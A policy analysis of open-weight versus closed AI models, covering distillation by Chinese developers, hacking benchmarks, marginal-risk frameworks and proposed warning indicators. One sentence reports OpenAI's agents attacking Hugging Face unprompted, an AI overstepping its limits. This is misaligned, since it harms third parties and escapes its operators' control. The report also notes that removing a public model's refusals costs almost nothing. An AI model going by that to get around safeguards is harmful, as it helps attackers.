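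The accusers hold most of the evidence. Anthropic says it used IP addresses and other technical data to trace accounts to particular companies and, in some cases, to named researchers. It also says other companies had seen some of the same activity. Its post describes this evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

The agencies' advisory contains at least one error that outsiders can check. It says that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 and V3 were both out by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but then their dates are wrong. The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had published for anyone to use, so not everything on the list was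 necessarily improper.

Some evidence comes from outside the companies and the government. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its responses, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that Kimi K3's training data included text written by Claude. It doesn't show how Moonshot got the text, since people post many of Claude's answers online. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that researchers complained about the lack of evidence for the American claim.

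The most direct support may come from a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who told Reuters that data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had become harder to obtain and that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. The source is anonymous but, unlike the American companies and agencies, seems to know Moonshot from within. If the account is right, Moonshot does distil American models, though Kimi K3's new architecture could still explain much of the model's improvement.

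### How much ability a student gains

Controlled experiments show more clearly what distillation can do, though most use very small student models. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on worked solutions from three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

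| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview's solutions | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's solutions | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's solutions | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Compared with training on final answers, training on the solutions raised the score by about 50 points on the easier test but by only one to five points on the harder one. The student's starting score was near zero, which also suggests that it could do more arithmetic than it had shown and that part of the gain came from learning to write out the steps. Summaries of the teacher's reasoning also helped, though less than the full version. A company that shows customers only a summary of its model's reasoning therefore makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it.

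Style seems to move more easily than accuracy. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) measured how far students with under a billion parameters had moved towards their teachers:

share of the gap closed = (trained student − untrained student) ÷ (teacher − untrained student)

For written summaries, training closed 92 percent of the gap between student and teacher in length, but only 12 percent of the gap in faithfulness to the source text. A student can therefore seem much closer to its teacher than it is, and a customer who reads a few answers may not notice.

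A student model's ability limits how much it can learn from a teacher. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), researchers gave students the opening of a teacher's solution and checked whether they could finish it. A student with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71 percent of the time, and one with 4 billion succeeded 92 percent of the time. But the stronger student had less to gain from distillation, because it could already solve more by itself. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation helped in most of the set-ups tested, but left a student worse than before on some tasks.

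Skill at long tasks, such as programming jobs with many steps, matters more for hacking than skill at school mathematics. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) let student models consult a stronger model whose weights they couldn't see, then tested them without it. Students that only imitated the advice scored 55.4, most of the 59.8 reached by students that also made their own attempts, which the training scored in light of the advice. Making and scoring those attempts takes computing power.

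A developer can transfer some skills without any training. In *D-Skill* (2026), a capable model compared a teacher model's and a student model's attempts at the same tasks and wrote instructions for the student to follow. The instructions improved the student's planning and checking but couldn't supply abilities it lacked, such as deeper calculation.

The students in three of these experiments had at most 4 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A large student can learn more from the same training text, but it has also learned more beforehand, so the net effect at that size is hard to predict. The experiments are consistent with a State Department cable from April 2026, which said that distilled models seem to match the originals on selected benchmarks but don't reproduce their full performance.

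Sources still disagree about how much of China's progress depends on distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

If the American account is right, blocking distillation should slow Chinese developers down, and Reuters' sources say it has done so since the autumn. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one source. But on November 19 the United States also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, so longer delays in 2027 could come from either the safeguards or the chip restrictions.

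### Does distillation explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking?

Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models by much more at building exploits than on general benchmarks. The Decoder suggests that distillation explains this. That explanation depends on Anthropic's filters, which block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few useful examples of exploit building. The official tests were run with such filters off and measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have accessed through the public service.

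Michael Kratsios, a White House official, says that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable. This is technically plausible, and the timing is tight but possible. Anthropic released Fable only about five weeks before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stage of K3's training, which is also the stage where distillation is most useful.

But a large gap can appear without any filter. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 36 points on CAISI's private programming test, although closed models answer programming questions freely. Kimi K3's 44-point gap on ExploitBench is only slightly wider, and the difficulty of the tests may explain part of both gaps.

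Z.ai's experience also weakens the idea. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies claim Z.ai distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Those models also have safeguards against hacking requests, but Z.ai still made GLM-5.3 much better at building exploits. Kimi K3's weakness may simply reflect what Moonshot chose to train it for.

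A fairer test would compare Kimi K3 with closed models on unpublished problems of equal difficulty, some in fields the filters block and some in fields they don't. If Kimi K3 trailed by the same amount in both, the filters wouldn't explain much of the gap. Until someone runs such a test, The Decoder's explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is correct, filters against misuse also slow the copying of the most dangerous skills.

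### Theft or ordinary practice

The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* reports that nearly 150 companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, signed a letter calling distillation an ordinary technique. By signing, OpenAI defended in general a practice it has accused DeepSeek of using against it. Anthropic did not sign. The editorial points out that Anthropic's preferred remedies, including chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, favour companies that already own the computing power.

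People who call distillation theft argue that it gives a competitor the results of expensive research for a fraction of the cost. Their case is strongest against the fake accounts and hidden locations that competitors used to get access. It is weaker against the training itself, because the agencies say the competitors bought premium subscriptions in bulk, so they paid for at least some of the answers, and the teacher model's owner still has everything it had before. American copyright law requires a human author, so the owner would probably have to rely on trade-secret law or its contract, which is hard to enforce against a company in Beijing.

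Critics also see a double standard, because American companies trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking. That complaint is fair, but using false accounts is still deceptive. Chinese developers themselves seem to see a difference between ordinary use of foreign models and organised collection, as Reuters reports that they asked their regulator for guidance on where one ends and the other begins.

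The US government has so far threatened more punishment than it has imposed. In April, a House committee advanced a bill that would publicly list companies responsible for such extraction and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table". As of mid-October, the government had blacklisted no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

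### Secure weights and a spreading capability

A student model that can do what made its teacher dangerous is a substitute for the teacher, whether the student's developer broke a contract or had permission. The legal status of the copying therefore makes little difference to the premise's assumption that closed models have no substitute.

Security rules for weights do little to prevent copying through a model's answers. Ten billion tokens of answers take up about 45 gigabytes, roughly 3 percent of the size of a 1.4-terabyte weights file, and customers receive them through the service the company sells. Under a cap of 10 megabits per second, sending them would take ten hours. California's SB 53 requires developers to report some thefts of weights, but sending millions of answers to fake accounts involves no access to the weights. A competitor could therefore copy much of what a model can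 do while the model's developer followed its security framework exactly and had nothing to report.

Developers can make copying harder. Anthropic has restricted users' ability to edit a conversation's history, which distillers had used to draw out reasoning. The agencies suggest giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers, or sending them to a weaker model without telling them. A wrongly suspected customer would then pay for worse answers without knowing why. If Moonshot did turn to Google and Meta when Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to copy, then a company's defences can protect its own model but still leave distillers able to copy the capability from a competitor's.

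Only a model that outsiders can't use is safe from distillation. A company that keeps its best model internal delays copying until it starts selling access. Strict filters on that access may keep the most dangerous skills from being copied for longer, but a competitor with a good programming model can try to train those skills itself. If that competitor then publishes its weights, as Moonshot and Z.ai usually do, everyone else gets the result without distilling anything.

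## If comparable weights are public, what do rules on closed models still achieve?

Once anyone can download a comparable model, rules on closed models do little to stop someone who is determined to misuse it and can afford to run it. The rules still keep the newest abilities from the public for some months, help catch people who misuse closed models despite the alternative, and govern what developers do with their own systems. The delay is probably the most valuable of these effects, but only if defenders use the time.

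The argument that such rules achieve little has three premises:

- An open-weight model is about as capable as the regulated closed one.
- People who want to misuse it can run it.
- They would choose it over the closed model.

If all three premises are true, a filter on the closed model mostly changes which model a criminal uses, while honest customers still put up with the filter's mistakes. The reasoning is valid, but each premise is true only for some model abilities and some misusers.

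### Is the public model really comparable?

A filter on a closed model keeps something from misusers only if the model could otherwise do more for them than an open one:

ability kept from misusers = closed model without filters − the higher of (the same model with filters, the best open-weight model)

With their filters off, the best American closed models averaged 76 percent in July 2026 on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build browser exploits. UK AISI and CAISI measured the open-weight Kimi K3 at 32 percent. If the filters kept the closed models below 32 percent for customers, misusers could do no better than Kimi K3, 44 points lower than the unfiltered closed models. The filters would have made no difference to what misusers could do if an open-weight model had also scored 76 percent, however well they worked.

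A lag of a few months can represent a lot of ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend,

task length for closed models ÷ task length for open models = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If open-weight models lag by four months, closed models can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long. If they lag by seven months, the figure is about 2.8 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubled every three months, the same lags would correspond to tasks 2.5 and 5 times as long. The difference in ability could then grow even if open-weight developers stayed the same number of months behind.

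Closed frontier models have advanced a lot since the spring. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models took over a simulated network that had much stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route through it. With their safeguards off, both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network and that a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Almost any criminal could afford that, so OpenAI's safeguards and limits on access are the only barriers to such an attack. Rules that require these protections still matter for this model unless an open-weight model can do the same.

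Public weights will also stay comparable to closed ones only if developers keep publishing strong models. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reported that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release. In biology, public models may be further behind. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) reports Tencent's statement that Hy4 scored 30.4 out of 100 on a test of designing experiments, clearly below the leading models. That is one company's account of its own model, but it is a reason to keep the rules on biology, whatever open models can do in hacking.

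### Can misusers run it, and would they?

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, is a 1.56-terabyte download. CafeF says running it takes a server with about eight specialised Nvidia chips. With eight chips, each would have to hold 195 gigabytes of the weights (1,560 ÷ 8), which only recent data-centre chips can do. A criminal group could rent such a server or pay for a hosted copy. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists Moonshot's own service at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A hosted copy is easier to use, but the host can watch what its customers do.

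Some people clearly do misuse models with public weights. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, but they don't say whether the hackers ran their own copies or used someone else's service.

Attackers have a financial reason to prefer open-weight models. The testing company Vals had models carry out multi-step attacks on simulated company networks. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that an attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol. An attacker running a private copy also doesn't have to get past a provider's filters or risk losing an account.

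Yet some dangerous people still use closed models, and monitoring catches some of them. In 2026, when open-weight models were easy to find, Anthropic caught users doing work with Claude that could support biological weapons. They may have wanted the better model or not realised that anyone was watching. The number of banned accounts doesn't measure how common this choice is, because nobody counts the people who use a private copy of an open-weight model instead.

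The argument also applies only to misuse by outsiders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no customer had asked them to, and the attack would have been just as dangerous if a rival had already published an equally good model. Rules on internal testing, the security of unreleased models and honest reporting therefore still serve most of their purpose, whatever other developers publish.

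### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave this kind of reasoning a careful form. They define the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase harm from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. For each kind of misuse, they ask an analyst to:

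1. identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have
2. describe the risk that exists without open models
3. describe the existing defences
4. look for evidence that open models add risk those defences don't cover
5. consider how easily people could defend against the added risk
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its framework for assessing risk and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies weren't necessarily wrong, but on their own they couldn't show that open models made society less safe.

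The method can produce findings for or against open models. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. Attackers had tools for finding flaws long before AI models, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk from faked sexual images of real people to be considerable. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models ran on a phone or laptop, and victims had few good defences.

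The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. CrowdStrike's report and the results on simulated networks are good reasons to redo the analysis. Tse and colleagues add that most current evaluations don't systematically compare an open-weight model with existing tools and closed models.

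The argument against rules on closed models asks what a closed model without safeguards would add to the open-weight models people already have. The answer depends on the baseline, as it does when asking what an open release adds, and it is easy to choose a flattering one. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, the company said it had not advanced AI hacking ability overall. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored three points higher on a key benchmark. But outsiders can use Mythos 5 only on Anthropic's terms, so a criminal could not already download its full ability. A criminal could already download Moonshot's previous model, which scored 33 on the company's internal hacking benchmark. K3.1 Pro scored 81, so by this comparison the release added 48 points.

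Both baselines can be legitimate. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparison with a closed release, but say the analyst must then examine how well the closed model's safeguards work. The closed model's full score is close to what criminals can already get if a simple prompt defeats the safeguards, but not if they hold.

### A baseline that keeps rising

Even if developers choose the baseline honestly, each release raises it for the next one.

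Suppose every developer agrees to publish a model only if it scores at most 5 points above the best model already public on a test of some dangerous skill. The best public model starts at 20. After ten releases it could be at

20 + 10 × 5 = 70

Nobody has broken the agreement, and each developer can truthfully say that its own release changed little. Yet the last model would have been ten times over the limit if someone had proposed publishing it at the start.

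One fix is to also compare each new model with what was public on a fixed date. Suppose ten releases over three years each add 5 points. The developer of the tenth could report that it adds 5 points to what is public now and 50 to what was public three years ago. The 50 points are the right number for judging the agreement that allowed all ten releases, but they overstate what refusing the tenth could prevent, because the other nine would still be public. The 5 points are the right number for that decision.

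The total also leaves out any improvement in defences. If hospitals and software companies have become much harder to attack in those three years, a score of 70 may be no more dangerous than 20 was at the start. But someone would have to measure that improvement, and developers can't assume that defences have kept pace.

### Company policies on rivals' releases

Companies have written similar reasoning into their own policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements in a capability area if another developer released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the situation was real and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other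 developer's.

A developer can easily keep its safeguards stronger than those of a developer that has published its weights, because users can remove most of the safeguards from a public model. The condition about overall risk is harder to meet, because weakening the filters on a closed model adds little risk only if that model can't do much more than the public one, and the most recent closed models usually can.

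Anthropic changed its own policy for a related reason, which is that a pause by one company prevents little if others carry on. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge for cases where Anthropic doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors. This change has less to do with open weights than OpenAI's clause does, since a closed competitor can also remove the lead.

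That may well be true for a single company. But if every company reasons this way, none will pause, and each can cite the others as its reason. Open-weight and closed developers can also use each other as justification. Moonshot justified publishing K3.1 Pro by pointing to a closed model, and a closed developer could cite K3.1 Pro when it relaxes its safeguards. OpenAI's requirement to announce any such change would at least let outsiders see it happening. A government can also prevent this by setting a minimum standard that doesn't depend on what rivals do, as long as it can enforce it on all developers.

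### Preparation time after Mythos Preview

The best argument that rules on closed models still achieve something is that closed models usually gain new abilities before open ones do. AISI calls this lag a "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Defenders have this time only because the closed model's developer keeps the weights private and restricts misuse. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model, defenders would have had no time to prepare.

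Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimated, one should have matched it between August 7 and November 7. AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of how soon open models would match this particular jump, so the dates are only a rough guide.

Kimi K3, which came out in July, did not match Claude Mythos Preview. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's tests, reports that Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that summary, averaged 16. Kimi K3 completed the attack once and averaged 17 steps, much closer to Opus 4.6 than to Mythos Preview.

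K3.1 Pro is a stronger candidate. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model launched on October 23, available only through Moonshot's service. According to Metro Libre, the weights followed on November 4, three days before the end of the seven months. If K3.1 Pro is within three points of Mythos 5, which is newer than Mythos Preview, it has probably matched Mythos Preview on that benchmark.

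The evidence for this is still thin. Most of the scores come from Moonshot, and CafeF had seen no independent tests by November 8. Colville reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on hacking, and that the model refused none of the firm's questions on safety grounds. But beating other open-weight models doesn't show that it matches Mythos Preview. Testing K3.1 Pro on The Last Ones would compare the two more directly.

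Moonshot had tried to limit this ability by removing hacking material from the training data. It says the model would otherwise have scored 90.5 percent on the internal benchmark instead of 81. The previous model scored 33, so by that estimate the filtering removed about a sixth of the gain. Colville writes that Moonshot's team attributed the remaining gain to better general programming data. If so, open-weight developers who want better coding models will tend to catch up in hacking even when they try not to.

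Defenders used some of the seven months. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos Preview for defensive work, and Z.ai told organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to improve basic security and use AI in their defences. None of these accounts shows how many flaws organisations had fixed by November, which matters more than how many warnings they received.

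A simple sum shows how easily the time can run out:

time needed = time to get access + time to find the flaw + time to write the fix + time to install it

Suppose a company that makes hospital software waits a month for access to the best closed model, finds a serious flaw two weeks later and takes six weeks to write a fix. Its customers then take another three months to install it. The whole process takes six months, which is fast enough if open-weight models are seven months behind the best closed model, but not if they are four months behind. Publishing the fix also helps attackers, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed, so customers who are slow to install it may be at risk before any open-weight model has caught up.

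Some organisations also get less of this time than others. A small hospital, for example, has to wait for its suppliers to act. Developers therefore have reason to give early access to the companies whose fixes reach the most people, and governments have reason to help organisations that are slow to install fixes.

The next period began in September 2026, when OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between January and April 2027. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre called the results on AISI's harder network a significant step up, according to Help Net Security. He also cautioned that they don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. His agency again advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments, which they can still do before April.

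### The July letter and Amodei's response

On July 24, technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), against restricting open-weight models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 3, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the campaign to the release of Kimi K3. The Trump administration was considering action against open-weight models at the time.

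The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to attacks. They also say that open models let many more people find faults and build safeguards, as open-source software did. Closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and if everyone depends on a few of them, one failure affects many people. The signatories want governments to pay for computing power and testing tools and to avoid "premature restrictions".

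Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in this. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and companies that build products on AI want cheap models and a choice of suppliers. OpenAI is a less obvious signatory because it sells access to some of the best closed models. Its president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters the day before that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026).

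In a post published by Anthropic, which did not sign, Dario Amodei said the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and described those without dangerous abilities as "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a restriction would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his aim. He asked instead for controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

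He disagreed most directly with the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders. He wrote that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence could take years to develop and deliver. The signatories mostly had software in mind, where a company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of users. Both could be right about their own field, in which case a single policy for all open-weight models would be too strict for software or too loose for biology.

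The two sides are closer on testing than the dispute suggests. The signatories support rigorous evaluation, and AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay in favour of publishing frontier models, accepts that governments could require outside tests before release. Its author thinks developers should be free to publish unless there is confident evidence of a risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Amodei wants tests to settle the question in advance. But if David Krueger is right that tests can't show that a model is safe, many results will be inconclusive. Someone will then have to decide whether doubt counts for or against publishing, and neither side has proposed a precise rule for this.

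The essay also says that the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". That claim may have been reasonable in August 2025, but the hacking results of 2026 make it much harder to defend.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander takes a third position, that there is little point in fighting for restrictions now, because he expects criminals to do serious damage with open-weight models and governments to ban the models soon afterwards. He thinks early attacks will be small enough to serve as a warning, and that the roughly six-month lead of closed models leaves time to prepare. But a ban can't recall models already published, so this plan would work only if the most dangerous model came out after the warning. Alexander concedes that AI might improve too fast for a small biological attack to come first.

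### Defenders who use open models

The signatories' best example is probably Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 in July because closed models blocked its investigation. A filter that can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker harms the people it should protect. Kapoor and colleagues had identified the underlying difficulty in 2024. A defender doing legitimate work and an attacker preparing a crime both look for flaws in software, and they may word their requests identically.

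Closed developers can respond by checking who their users are. Anthropic chose the organisations that could use Mythos Preview, and OpenAI limits its Daybreak model to trusted partners. This works well for a large company that has time to apply, but it is less useful to a company that has just discovered a break-in and isn't on the list. That company could already have an open-weight model on its servers, and could use it without sending records of the attack to anyone else.

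The loss in quality may be small. In the Vals tests, DeepSeek's model completed 73 percent of the tasks and Daybreak 81 percent, according to The Geek. The head of Vals said the low price gives defenders a strong incentive to use open models. For example, a company can afford to scan all its software every week instead of once a year. Attackers pay the same low price, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that defenders have better access to their own systems and can use a model to analyse information that attackers can't see.

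None of this shows that defenders are better off when a developer publishes a new model to everyone at once. The signatories' argument is strongest when attackers already have a comparable model, because defenders without one are then at a disadvantage. Before then, publishing the model gives it to both sides on the same day. A developer could give defenders a head start, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but its two-week head start was very short compared with the time many organisations need to install a fix.

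Restrictions in one country could also leave its defenders dependent on models from another. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open-weight models would give other countries the lead in them. Hugging Face had already turned to a Chinese model in an emergency.

### Who can still be regulated?

After publication, governments can still regulate the companies that people rely on to get a model, run it or turn its advice into harm.

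| Who | What they can do | What they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that host the weights | Remove a model or its altered versions, or ask who is downloading it | Copies people already have, and sharing through other sites |
| Companies that run open-weight models for customers | Screen requests and ban users | People who run their own copy |
| Cloud companies that rent out machines | Check customers' identities and respond to complaints | Misuse they can't see, and attackers with their own hardware |
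| Businesses that build the model into products | Add filters and supervise its use | Misuse outside their products |
| Chip makers and exporters | Slow the training of future models | The use of existing models on chips people already have |
| Companies that make DNA to order | Check buyers and refuse dangerous sequences | Orders from companies that don't check, and weapons that don't need ordered DNA |
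| Banks and social media platforms | Block suspicious payments and remove harmful content | Anonymous or encrypted channels |

Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work on monitoring with the companies that run their models for customers. Moonshot already has a way to do this through its licence for K3.1 Pro, which, according to Metro Libre, requires a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign an agreement with Moonshot before offering the model as a service. The clause is probably about money, but the agreement could also require the host to screen requests. Small hosts wouldn't need an agreement, and a criminal host would ignore the requirement.

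Hosts would also face the same problem as OpenAI and Anthropic, because filtering hacking requests strictly will sometimes block defenders, while failing to do so will help attackers. Defenders and attackers with the right machines can both avoid the filter by running their own copies of the model.

Hosting sites can do more about specialised versions than about the original model. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that stopping the spread of general image models was no longer feasible, but that cracking down on versions made to fake sexual images was. The same approach could work for versions of a language model trained to write malicious software. It would mostly stop people who can't make such a version themselves.

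Export controls on chips take effect before a model is built. Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, so the controls also limit what Chinese developers can later publish. They do little about models that already exist. CafeF reports that Huawei's Ascend chips could run K3.1 Pro from the day its weights were released, so refusing to sell Nvidia chips would not have stopped people in China from using it.

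Controls on physical materials offer another chance to stop biological weapons. Someone with a model's advice may still need to order DNA, and the supplier can compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences and check the buyer. This screening works equally well whether the advice came from Claude, an altered copy of Kimi or a textbook. It fails if one supplier doesn't check, or if the attacker can find everything needed in ordinary shops or in nature. Amodei's worry about "widely available materials" is partly that this screening won't be enough.

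To hack software, an attacker with a model and an internet connection needs no special materials that a law could restrict. The best remaining protection is for companies to fix flaws in the software they make or run, so a law that makes them do it faster could reduce the harm from both open and closed models.

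## Which measurements would show that the premise has failed?

The clearest sign of failure would be a model that anyone can download, run cheaply and use for something that developers of closed models have to guard against. But by the time testers confirm this, the weights may have been public for weeks, so officials also need measurements that warn them earlier. They should decide in advance which results would count as failure, because bad results are easy to explain away.

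### Warning signs for assumptions

Military planners already have a method for this, called assumption-based planning, which RAND developed mainly for the US Army. They start with a finished plan and identify what has to be true for it to work. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* explains the method's five steps using a dinner date on a restaurant patio. The planner lists the plan's assumptions, then picks out the ones that are both "load-bearing" (the plan fails without them) and vulnerable, such as good weather.

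The other three steps deal with the risk that those assumptions fail. A signpost is an event or threshold showing that an assumption has failed or is dangerously weak, such as a forecast of rain that morning. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, such as phoning ahead to reserve a table. A hedging action prepares for its failure, such as asking a neighbour whether you could borrow their car if yours broke down.

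The method is most useful for assumptions that nobody has written down. In 1987 Dewar and his colleagues found that a proposed American military doctrine depended on the United States keeping its lead in long-range weapons. The planners changed the doctrine to address this assumption openly, even though it was reasonable and turned out to be right. Some AI rules similarly depend on closed models staying ahead.

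Leveson (2015), an engineer at MIT, applied the idea to industrial accidents in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption is broken or dangerously weak and that someone needs to act. Each indicator should correspond to a particular assumption. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month, and none of them helped predict the accident.

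Her main example is the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Staff had turned off the refrigeration unit that kept a toxic chemical cool, probably to save money. They had also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, so it could no longer give an early warning. An audit two years before the accident had found many of the plant's faults, but the company didn't make sure anyone fixed them.

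### The American plan to monitor before restricting

The US government has considered using similar indicators for open-weight models. On July 30, 2024, NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and technology, recommended that the government monitor these models but not restrict those then available (NTIA, 2024). NTIA's *Recommendations* explain that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

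NTIA wanted officials to collect evidence on each risk and act when it crossed a set threshold. Every risk would have its own leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses. NTIA also wanted the government to test closed models that were ahead of the open ones, because their abilities show what open-weight models may soon be able to do. It called the capability lag between the two the "policymaking runway". It warned that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks.

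In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report, but federal testing of open-weight models continued. CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and later tested DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

However, the government doesn't seem to have set public thresholds. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI compares the model's scores with those of other models, but doesn't give a score at which either government would act. The June 2026 executive order uses a classified threshold, but The Next Web reports that the reviews based on it don't cover open models. By NTIA's reasoning, officials could still use test results from closed models as a warning about future open ones.

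### Seven indicators

The seven indicators below and their failure values are this report's own proposals, but most of the readings come from published tests and estimates. Some failure values would show that part of the premise is already broken, while others would show only that it is dangerously weak.

| What to measure | Part of the premise | Value that counts as failure | Latest reading (late 2026) |
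|---|---|---|---|
| Lag on tests of a dangerous skill | No substitute | Shorter than defenders need, about 6 months for software | 6 to 7 months for hacking |
| Best open-weight model against a capability threshold | Non-publication, no substitute | One published model at a level where closed developers add safeguards | Possibly reached for hacking, unclear for biology |
| Cost of removing safeguards | No substitute | Less than the cost of one attack | Close to zero for refusals |
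| Cost of running the model | No substitute | Under $10,000 per successful attack | About $20 to $1,000 for a working browser exploit |
| Share of models near a threshold whose holder a rule can reach | Accountability | Anything below 100% | 0 of 8 open-weight models under California's law |
| Security level against the level needed, and reported thefts | Custody | One level too low, or one confirmed theft | About one level too low, no known theft of a recent frontier model |
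| Scale and yield of distillation | No substitute | A student closes half the gap to its teacher on a dangerous skill | Nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, yield unknown |

### The lag on dangerous skills

In the earlier example of a hospital-software company, the whole process took six months, from getting access to a closed model to customers installing the fix. Other products will need more or less time. In biology, a defence may take years to develop, so no realistic lag would be long enough and the indicator is of little use.

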